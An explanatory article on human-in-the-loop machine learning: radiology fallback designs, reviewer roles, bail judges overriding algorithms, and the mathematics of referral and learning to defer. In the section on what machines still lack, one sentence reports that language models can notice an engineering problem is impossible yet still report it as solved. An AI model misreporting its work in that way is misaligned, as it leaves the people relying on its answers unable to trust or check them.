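# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: when human judgement is needed and how knowledge moves between people and machines

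## What a person in the loop does

Human-in-the-loop machine learning is any arrangement in which a person helps train a machine-learning system or make its decisions. The person may be a paid annotator who labels photographs, or a doctor who reads the scans that a program could not sort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three sources. In aviation, the person in the loop was a user who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it was someone who had to authorise a consequential action, and in machine learning, it was someone whose interactions with a system helped to train it further. People now use the phrase for all three roles, sometimes for the same system.

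Much of the practical interest is in the fallback design, in which the machine decides by default and a person steps in only for exceptions, doubts or errors. Chest X-rays illustrate its appeal. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that chest X-rays make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and that the United Kingdom has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, with an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. Many of those images show nothing wrong. If a program could report the normal ones on its own, radiologists would have more time for the others.

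### From examples to decisions

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. In supervised learning, the usual kind, the model learns patterns from examples labelled with the right answer, then predicts the answer for new data (Andersen and Maalej, 2023, *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*). For a hospital that screens X-rays, the examples are old images that a radiologist has labelled, for instance as "normal" or "collapsed lung". Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The numbers then usually stay fixed until somebody trains the program again.

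A machine-learning model typically produces a score. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes a commercial program, hChestXR, that gives each X-ray a separate confidence score from 1 to 100 for each of eight findings, including fracture and fluid around the lung. The score is the prediction, and a cut-off turns it into a decision. The manufacturer counts any score above 50 as positive and the rest as negative, so 51 and 99 lead to the same result. A score of 80 does not necessarily mean that the program is right 80% of the time. The researchers could not check this because they did not have access to scores of 50 and below.

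Whoever sets the cut-off chooses which mistakes to accept. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the program flags, and specificity is the share of normal images that it recognises as normal. Moving the cut-off raises one and lowers the other. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for eleven studies. In a Danish study of 1,529 images from hospital patients, the program flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays but recognised only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Used autonomously, it would have cleared 130 images, ten of them wrongly, and left radiologists 1,399 to read. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the program cleared 99.8% of them and missed 1,011 of the 3,033 that were abnormal.

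Coverage, the share of cases the machine decides without a person, was under a tenth in Denmark and nearly total in India, where the program missed a third of the disease. Vasilev and colleagues put the average at 42.3%, but results depended heavily on whether the images came from hospital patients or from the general population, where most people are well.

### Five roles in one hospital

Radiologists at such a hospital can be in the loop in at least five ways. The first is labelling the images used to train the program. To save effort, engineers often use active learning, in which the program ranks unlabelled images by how much a label is likely to improve it. A radiologist labels the top-ranked images, the engineers retrain the program, and the cycle repeats until the budget is spent or the program is accurate enough. Labelling requires judgement. Nash and colleagues point out that radiologists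 have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray, and that what is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young one. A radiologist who labels old scars as normal is in effect deciding that the program may clear later patients who have them.

Once the program is in use, radiologists may decide the cases it hands over. This is called referral (deferral in the technical literature), and how a machine should choose the cases is a mathematical subject in itself. Andersen and Maalej describe a version in which people decide whatever the model is unsure of. Nash and colleagues discuss a wider version for X-rays, in which the program reports only the normal images and a radiologist gets all the others, including obvious tumours as well as doubtful shadows. British rules on medical radiation currently forbid this because a human operator must give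 the final signature on every report. Regulation in the European Union has moved faster. The company Oxipit already had a CE mark, the EU's product approval, for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own, and in September 2026 *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported the first such approval for mammograms. According to Vara, the Berlin company that makes the mammogram software, at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software does not classify as clearly normal.

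A person may instead approve the machine's answers. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, a generative AI system drafts the X-ray report and a radiologist checks it. Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* reports that Samir Abboud, the chief of emergency radiology there, used to finish a report in as little as 75 seconds and now needs about 45. Unlike a radiologist in a referral system, Abboud sees every case, but the AI's answer is already on the screen when he does. Replacing that answer with a different one is called an override. It is unclear how often people override the machine when they should, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other available evidence contradicts it.

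Other people watch the system as a whole. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the radiologist who corrects one patient's report from the designer who looks for drift across many reports and the compliance officer who can order retraining. Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. Watching is harder when the program works alone, because a hospital normally finds errors by comparing readings and has nothing to compare if nobody reads the images the program clears. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of these images. Vara says its software automates part of the monitoring by tracking each site's hardware and daily performance signals, and returns the site to full human reading when a signal goes outside set limits.

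Finally, someone may hear appeals. Nash and colleagues would let the treating doctor ask for a radiologist's review and let patients opt out, partly because UK data protection law gives people a right to refuse significant decisions that a machine makes alone. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a similar arrangement at a Singapore clinic, where doctors who are uncertain about an X-ray that the software sorted as normal can send it for early review, although radiologists there still report every image. Appeals depend on someone having a reason to doubt the result, and patients seldom have one when they have just been told their lungs are clear.

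### Whether there is a loop at all

These roles give the radiologist very different amounts of control. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ask whether there would be an output without the person. If there would not, the person is a gate. If the process runs by default and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a switch. Baum and Laux would keep "in the loop" for gates and say "on the loop" for switches. A radiologist who must sign each report is a gate for every patient. Under the fallback design, the same radiologist is a gate only for referred images. For cleared images, a person is at best a switch, and only if they check the report before it takes effect. An audit the following week can improve the program but comes too late to change that report. A patient told only that a radiologist is "in the loop" cannot tell which of these applies.

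A person's role differs most between training and decision. When a radiologist labels an old image, that patient gains nothing, but the label slightly influences every later output. When the radiologist corrects today's report, today's patient benefits, but the program will make the same mistake tomorrow unless someone stores the correction and retrains the program on it. So a hospital can put a lot of human work into training without protecting any particular patient, or have radiologists check reports carefully without the program ever improving.

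Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, base an objection on this gap. A loop is a path that returns to where it began. A remotely controlled robot has one, because its sensors send readings to a controller that sends instructions back to its motors, and an engineer can place a person on that path. They argue that deployed decision systems have no return path, because information arrives from many sources and a decision goes out, but nobody routinely expects the outcome to be fed back. They accept that interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback changes the model, contains a real loop. But they consider such systems nowhere near ready for consequential decisions, and say that learning loops were never meant to provide oversight. Their title is modelled on "greenwashing". The phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound supervised without specifying what the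 supervisor can see or change. Using it can also benefit an organisation, because some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

This disagreement is partly about the metaphor of a loop, and a hospital could resolve that part by building the missing path back to the model. Andersen and Maalej describe a way to do this, in which labels that arise in everyday use go into regular retraining. Putting a radiologist at the end of a referral queue does not create that path. Wilson and colleagues' practical advice is sound whether or not one accepts the word "loop". They suggest asking whether the person takes part in learning or in deciding and, if in deciding, what evidence there is that their involvement makes a difference.

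Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, identify a different confusion, about who is in charge. They define a human-in-the-loop system as one in which the machine makes the decision and people supply corrections, as with a program that recommends videos. In many systems called human-in-the-loop, a person actually decides and the machine assists, which they call AI-in-the-loop. In one of their examples, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury, a program warns about the diabetes, and the physician decides whether the pain justifies the drug. Without the program, the physician would still treat the patient. They would judge the two kinds of system by different measures. Accuracy may be enough for a machine that decides, but a machine that assists should be judged by what happens to the people it is meant to help.

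The two kinds can be nested. Sorting an X-ray as normal is a narrow task that a machine might handle, but deciding what to do next is wider. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though the X-ray is normal. The fallback design puts the radiologist in the machine's loop, but if the program clears that smoker's X-ray, someone must still be responsible for the wider decision.

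### What the person is for

Whether a human fallback is adequate depends on its purpose, which the people who require one often do not state. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats human-in-the-loop systems, lists nine purposes. The hospital examples in the table are illustrations.

| Purpose | What the person is there to do | At the X-ray hospital |
|---|---|---|
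| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or fit a general result to one case | Spot a tumour the program missed |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it fails | Read every image during a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explain why a patient needs no further scan |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Give a possible cancer a human hearing |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Sign the report |
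| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Appear in the safety policy |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Hold a result until a second look |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Preserve radiology posts |
| Interface | Connect users with the system | Put the output into plain words |

What a person in the loop needs depends on why they are there. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs to understand how the machine reached them but doesn't need the power to change them, and someone who is there to take the blame needs no power. A radiologist with ten seconds per image may be adequate for taking the blame but useless for catching errors. Crootof and colleagues also warn that a stated purpose can conceal another, as when a profession talks about errors to defend its jobs.

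They call the most common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap". The letters stand for "men are better at" and "machines are better at", after a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 for air traffic control, which assigned routine work to machines and improvisation to humans. The list is partly right, but people fall into the trap when they conclude that adding a person to a machine yields the strengths of both, and overlook the new failures that the combination creates. A human driver may well handle strange debris on the road better than software. But US regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had handed back control less than a second before impact, which is too little time for any driver to improvise well.

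Adding a person can still help. In Michigan, an automated system accused people of unemployment benefit fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong when no human took part, compared with 44% when someone reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap may not be entirely due to the reviewers. Even if it was, they still left far too many errors uncorrected.

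Gaube and colleagues set out three levels of ambition for corrective work. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the person must notice a wrong answer that looks like any other. The most demanding is synergy, where people and machine together do better than either alone.

### The argument for a human fallback

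The usual argument for the fallback design, the corrective argument, is that the machine handles the volume, the person catches what it cannot handle, and the arrangement keeps working over time. If this argument failed, someone might still want a radiologist for the sake of dignity or accountability, but they would need to defend the arrangement on those grounds rather than on its accuracy. The corrective argument has five premises. The first three concern the decisions the hospital makes today, and the last two concern whether it will still make them well in ten years.

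1. **Some cases need a person.** For some X-rays the program's answer is not good enough, or is not the kind of answer the situation calls for.
2. **The machine can pick them out.** It has to do so before anyone has read the image, and an image it clears by mistake never reaches the radiologist.
3. **The person decides them well.** The radiologist must do better than the program on the referred images in particular, which are likely to be harder than an ordinary day's pile.
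4. **The machine learns from the result.** The radiologist's decisions must find their way back into training, and must be sound enough to improve the program.
5. **The person stays able to do it.** A radiologist who rarely sees a normal chest any more must still be able to judge the difficult ones, and to read everything if the program fails.

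## Which decisions need human judgement

People may be needed for two kinds of task, prediction and judgement. A prediction estimates how likely something is, such as the chance that a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. A judgement settles what matters in the case and what to do about it. For example, a bail judge in the United States decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing a court date or committing a new offence, yet one releases the defendant and the other doesn't, because they disagree about how much risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. Neither has made a factual error, and more data would not settle their disagreement.

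A Minneapolis Fed article on judges and algorithms describes setting money bail as essentially a prediction. That description is fair once someone has decided how much risk to accept. Researchers also use "judgement" for predictions that people make without a formula, so much of the evidence on human judgement is evidence on human prediction.

### Formulas, clinicians and the broken leg

Simple formulas were making better predictions than experts long before machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the forecasts of experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of statistical rules. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the experts had.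 In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

Meehl partly blamed clinicians' habit of ignoring base rates (how common an outcome is in general). Their inconsistency matters at least as much. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers and compared the two on new cases. The formula almost always did better than the clinician it was based on. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it weighed the test results the same way every time.

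Meehl allowed one exception, now called the broken-leg case. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance, based on past habits, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula. The injury is too rare for a formula to include, easy to check and close to decisive. Most facts that tempt people to overrule a formula are weaker. A recruiter who dislikes a candidate's handshake has also noticed something the formula lacks, but it probably predicts very little. Letting people override a formula therefore helps only if they can tell strong evidence, like the broken leg, from weak evidence, like the handshake.

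A person can sometimes catch a machine's mistake, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles, but Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five was too few for a real attack and treated the alarm as false. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* retells the story but warns against generalising from it, since nobody counts the times when a warning system correctly stayed silent.

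### When expert intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein spent years studying experts who seemed to know what they were doing. Fire commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed to work. Neonatal intensive care nurses could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive, though at first they could not explain how. Daniel Kahneman had the opposite experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure of each assessment, even after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Klein and Kahneman set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

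Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. A burning building often shows signs before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. Stock prices are not regular enough, because any public information that predicted a share price would already be in the price. A commander may lack practice with skyscrapers that have unexpected structural damage, even if those buildings behave regularly.

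Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the infection and made his hunches come true. Bail judges have a milder version of this problem. They may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but they never find out that a jailed one would have behaved well. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that lists court judges and personnel selectors among the professions that perform poorly, while nurses and physicians did well at some of their tasks and badly at others. An expert's confidence is little help in telling which judgements are reliable, since it often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is.

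The two conditions pose a problem for the fallback design, because a regular environment with plenty of feedback is also where a machine can learn from examples. Experts therefore tend to be trustworthy in the same places as machines. Meeting the conditions shows that an expert has skill, but not that the expert is more accurate than a good model. Researchers in Klein's field compare experts with their best colleagues, while those in Kahneman's compare them with the best available formula. On accuracy alone, the strongest candidates for a human role are experts who have learned reliable cues that the machine doesn't receive, such as a nurse who can see the baby when the program has only the chart.

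### Five marks of complex judgement

A decision calls for complex judgement if relevant facts are missing from the record, people dispute what the right answer would be, the case is new, the decision-maker must explain the decision to somebody, or somebody must first work out what the question is. The table applies these five criteria to four decisions. In child welfare, a caseworker must decide whether to investigate a "referral", which is a report that a child may be at risk.

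| Mark | Routine chest X-ray | Bail | Hiring | Child-welfare referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded facts | Sometimes, such as symptoms missing from the request form | Often, such as mental health or family support | Often, such as how someone works with others | Nearly always, since few people see inside the home |
| Disputed answer | Seldom; a CT scan or later illness can usually settle it | Little, where the law sets a single aim | Much; managers differ on what makes a good employee | Much; safety competes with the harm an investigation does |
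| Novelty | Rare | Rare | High for a newly created post | Common, as family problems combine in unusual ways |
| Reasons owed | Few when the result is normal | Strong; the defendant may lose their liberty | Some, though many rejected applicants get none | Strong, to both parents and child |
| Question to frame | No; the request sets it | No; release or detain | Yes; what does the post need? | Yes; is this neglect, poverty or a family dispute? |

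Child welfare decisions have all five marks, but other decisions have only some of them. A bail decision is grave and carries a strong duty to give reasons, but the question is narrow. When sentencing the same defendant, the judge may weigh several aims at once, and the right answer becomes open to dispute. A hiring decision can be less serious and carry only a weak duty to explain it, but the question is open. The seriousness of a decision therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to define.

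The reasons a decision needs human judgement call for different remedies. If a fact is missing, a hospital can add a box to its request form, and the program may then need no help. If a new kind of case arrives, a person has to judge it then. If people disagree about aims, someone with the authority to set the policy has to settle it, perhaps long before any particular case, and a radiologist at the end of a referral queue doesn't have that authority.

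### Judges who overrode an algorithm

Bail is a good test of whether discretion improves prediction, because the law can give judges a single, measurable aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, with misconduct defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A points system based on age, criminal record and current charges gave each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

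A strict judge will see little misconduct simply by jailing more people. To remove this effect, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the result with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as safest:

*effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released*

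A positive number means that the judge did worse. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order scores zero, so the measure tests only prediction, not the judgement about how much risk to accept.

The algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges jailed, and nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if free. The researchers dealt with this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, they examined how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. Without this step, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

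By one estimate, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors in its formula. They were no more experienced, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used information outside the formula. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling, and the weaker ones to require money bail. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested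 for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became harsher towards other, unrelated defendants. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, with no such drop among the better judges.

Some cases do involve facts that should override the formula, and a minority of judges can recognise them. A policy that relied on those judges would be hard to build, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them. Much of the information outside the formula was also in writing. Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that could include an officer's note about signs of mental illness. A better formula might use such notes, but somebody would still have to meet the defendant and write them.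 This suggests that people may sometimes be more useful for gathering facts than for weighing them.

Studies in other fields have found similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires, and a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. None of this evidence shows how well people decide when they disagree about the aim, since the method needs an agreed outcome to measure.

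### What machines still lack in late 2026

Current general-purpose models can take in far more of a case than the bail algorithm, which was a table of points. Their main remaining weakness on simple tasks is consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

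Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. But the drop still matters to a hospital that wants to leave thousands of cases to a machine. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than with text. The exam consists of questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so its scores do not measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. The gap is also closing, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months.

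Model performance is more uneven on difficult work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Of 699 model-task pairs, 26 earned full credit on every run and 14 earned nothing on every run. In the other 659, the model was partly right or right only some of the time. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, and each scored higher on some of them. A second model might therefore catch some of the errors that a fallback design assigns to a person.

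Framing the question is a separate difficulty. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), four models solved all 52 standard problems, but according to the paper, models can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. Someone who sees only the final answer would not learn that the problem was impossible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists further human advantages, including coherence over long projects, learning from few examples and knowing when one is likely to be wrong. Much of its evidence concerns models from 2023 to 2025 that better ones have since replaced, and it acknowledges that the human lead has been shrinking.

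People are unreliable too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders marked computing work using the same marking scheme. They barely agreed with one another, or with themselves when they marked the same work again. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of questions about real images, while people beat all the base models on simulated ones. When movement changed the right answer, people often answered as if nothing had moved. The comparison is rough because the people and the models saw different subsets of the questions, but it suggests that they make different mistakes. If so, a person can improve accuracy even without being more reliable overall.

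### Reasons that fade and reasons that need not

If accuracy is the only reason to involve a person, the case for doing so weakens whenever the machine improves. Other reasons do not depend on who predicts better. A decision that takes away someone's liberty may need to come from an office with recognised authority (legitimacy). The person affected may be entitled to question whoever made the decision and hold them responsible (answerability). And where people disagree about values, there may be no correct answer for a machine to predict. Petrov had reasons of both kinds. He thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, and he did not want to be the one to complete the destruction of the planet. A better detector would have made it unnecessary to reason from the number of missiles, but it could not have settled whether to retaliate.

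In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that military systems need human judgement. A targeting program may correctly identify an enemy combatant but fail to detect a moral reason not to attack. They argue that people can bear moral responsibility, which machines cannot, and that people respond to situations in ways nobody can codify, since engineers would otherwise have built those abilities into the machine. The second argument is weak against machine learning, which needs no hand-written rules. The first is stronger because it does not depend on people being able to do something machines can't. Even so, Wood and Rebera accept that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person has any real control.

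These reasons can also be overstated. Answering to voters did not clearly improve judges' decisions in one study. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. A recommendation can also shift blame away from the judge. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that they did so by reducing judges' liability for mistakes, even though the judges still signed the decisions.

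A dispute about values does not always require a person to decide each case, either. A legislature could debate how much pretrial risk to accept, publish the threshold and let a machine apply it. Voters might find that easier to challenge than the private thresholds of about sixty judges. A published threshold cannot account for a defendant's unforeseen circumstances, which is a reason to keep individual hearings. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, though, the hearing generally took less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions.

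## How a machine chooses the cases it hands to a person

In a fallback design, the program sorts the cases before a person sees them, so even a skilled reviewer cannot catch an X-ray that the program wrongly cleared. Researchers have treated this sorting as a mathematical problem since the 1950s. Their rules assume that every case has a right answer that somebody could eventually check, so the rules do not cover disputes about aims.

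### Chow's rule

The simplest rule compares two costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a referral costs *c*, whatever the case. The model gives each possible answer a probability, and *p* is the probability of the likeliest one. If the model answers, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is also 1 − *p*. A referral costs *c*. The cheaper policy is therefore:

*refer the case when 1 − p > c; otherwise give the likeliest answer*

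This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives a general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a mistake costs five times as much as a referral, *c* is 0.2 and the model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. If a mistake costs fifty times as much, it should be at least 98% sure. A hospital would probably treat a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm. The rule then compares expected costs instead of probabilities, but the reasoning is the same.

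The rule depends only on whether the top probability is high enough, not on its exact value. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that when *c* is 0.2, the model answers whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96. They use this to train a referral rule without estimating probabilities, partly because deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition, often estimate them badly.

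### Selective prediction

It is often hard to put a number on the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, where nobody can easily say what a handover costs compared with an error. Selective prediction avoids the problem by setting a target instead of a price. It adds to the model a selection function, which decides whether to use each answer. Two numbers describe the result. One is coverage, and the other is selective risk:

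*selective risk = errors on the cases the machine keeps ÷ number of cases it keeps*

The selection function is usually a confidence score with a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident predictions are more often correct, also lowers the selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. A hospital that will accept at most 1% error can fix the risk and maximize coverage. If the limit is instead that its radiologists have time for only 300 images a day, the hospital can fix the coverage and minimize the risk.

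Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a confidence threshold so that, with high probability, a network's error rate on the cases it keeps stays below a chosen target. They took a network that was about 93.5% accurate at sorting small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Its last layer, called a softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and they used the largest as the confidence score. They then searched for a threshold using about 5,000 labelled photographs. For each threshold they tried, they calculated an upper limit on the true error rate, with less than a 0.1% chance that any limit in the whole search was too low. With a target of 1% error, the network kept 78.6% of a fresh set of photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it kept 96%.

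The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the softmax score with one that measured how much the network's output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the other.

The guarantee holds only if new photographs come from the same source as the labelled ones. It also covers only the photographs the network keeps. In a fallback design, a person handles the others.

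### A thousand cases

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, and selective risk excludes referred cases. Neither accounts for how often the person will be right. To see why this matters, suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases in three groups, sorted by the machine's confidence, and that this confidence is accurate.

| Machine's confidence | Cases | Machine right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
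| High | 700 | 98% | 92% |
| Middling | 200 | 85% | 92% |
| Low | 100 | 60% | 55% |

The machine alone gets 686 + 170 + 60 = 916 cases right, and the person alone gets 644 + 184 + 55 = 883. The obvious policy of referring the 100 cases with the lowest confidence lowers the machine's total to 911, because the person gets 55 of them right and the machine gets 60. These might be blurred images that nobody can read well. If the hospital refers the middle 200 instead, the total rises to 930, because the person gets 184 of those right and the machine gets 170.

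| Cases referred | Right answers in total | Machine's error rate on the cases it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 916 | 8.4% |
| The 100 with low confidence | 911 | 4.9% |
| The 300 with low or middling confidence | 925 | 2.0% |
| The 200 with middling confidence | 930 | 6.75% |
| All | 883 | – |

No confidence threshold can produce the best result, because any threshold that refers the middle group also refers the group below it. The best threshold gets 925 cases right and uses 300 of the person's readings instead of 200. The last column shows that selective risk can be a misleading measure of a team's performance. When the hospital refers the 100 hardest cases, the machine's error rate on the cases it keeps falls from 8.4% to 4.9%, but patients get five more wrong answers overall.

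Even the best policy gains only 14 right answers from 200 referrals, or 7%. If having a person read a case costs more than 7% of what an error costs, the hospital should refer nothing.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) concluded from medical applications that deciding which cases to automate requires estimating both the algorithm's error and the human's error on each case, not just comparing their average accuracy.

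### Learning to defer

Learning to defer builds the person's accuracy into the training. The system has two parts: a classifier *h*, which gives an answer *h(x)* to case *x*, and a rejector *r*, which outputs 1 to refer the case and 0 to keep it. The true answer is *y* and the person's answer is *m*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define a joint loss that counts the mistakes of whichever one decides:

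*L(h, r) = average of { (1 − r(x)) · [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · [m ≠ y] }*

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. When the machine keeps a case, *r(x)* is 0, so the second term disappears and only the machine's mistake counts. When it refers the case, only the person's mistake counts.

The best possible rule follows from looking at one kind of case at a time. If the machine keeps the case, it should give the likeliest answer, and its chance of error is then 1 minus the probability of that answer. If it refers the case, the chance of error is 1 minus the person's chance of being right. Choosing the smaller of the two gives what statisticians call the Bayes-optimal rule:

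*refer x when P(person is right | x) ≥ P(likeliest answer is right | x)*

The vertical bar means "given what the record shows about this case". In the example, the rule refers the middle group, because 92% is more than 85%, and keeps the other two. If the person's time has a price, the hospital subtracts it from the left-hand side. Chow's rule is the special case in which the expected loss from using the person is the same number, *c*, for every case. A hospital that refers by confidence alone in effect treats its radiologists as equally reliable on every image.

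### Training both parts together

The joint loss is hard to minimise directly. Training improves a model through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually changes none of the model's answers, so the number of mistakes stays the same and doesn't show which adjustments help. The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smoother function that is easier to minimise and has nearly the same best solution (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*). Mozannar and Sontag found a surrogate loss for learning to defer that provably leads to the Bayes-optimal rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

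Their method treats "refer" as one more possible answer. If there are ten classes, the network produces eleven scores, and a softmax turns them into eleven shares that add up to 1. Write *s(y)* for the share that goes to the true answer and *s(refer)* for the share that goes to referral. The loss on each training record is:

*surrogate loss = −log s(y) − [m = y] · log s(refer)*

The quantity −log *s* is zero when the share *s* is 1 and grows without limit as *s* approaches zero. The first term is the standard loss for training a classifier, and it pushes the network towards the true answer. The second term pushes it towards referral, but only on records where the person was right. Where the person was wrong, only the first term applies, and because the shares must add up to 1, raising the share of the true answer tends to lower the share of referral. The trained system refers a case if the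 share of referral is at least as large as the share of every ordinary answer.

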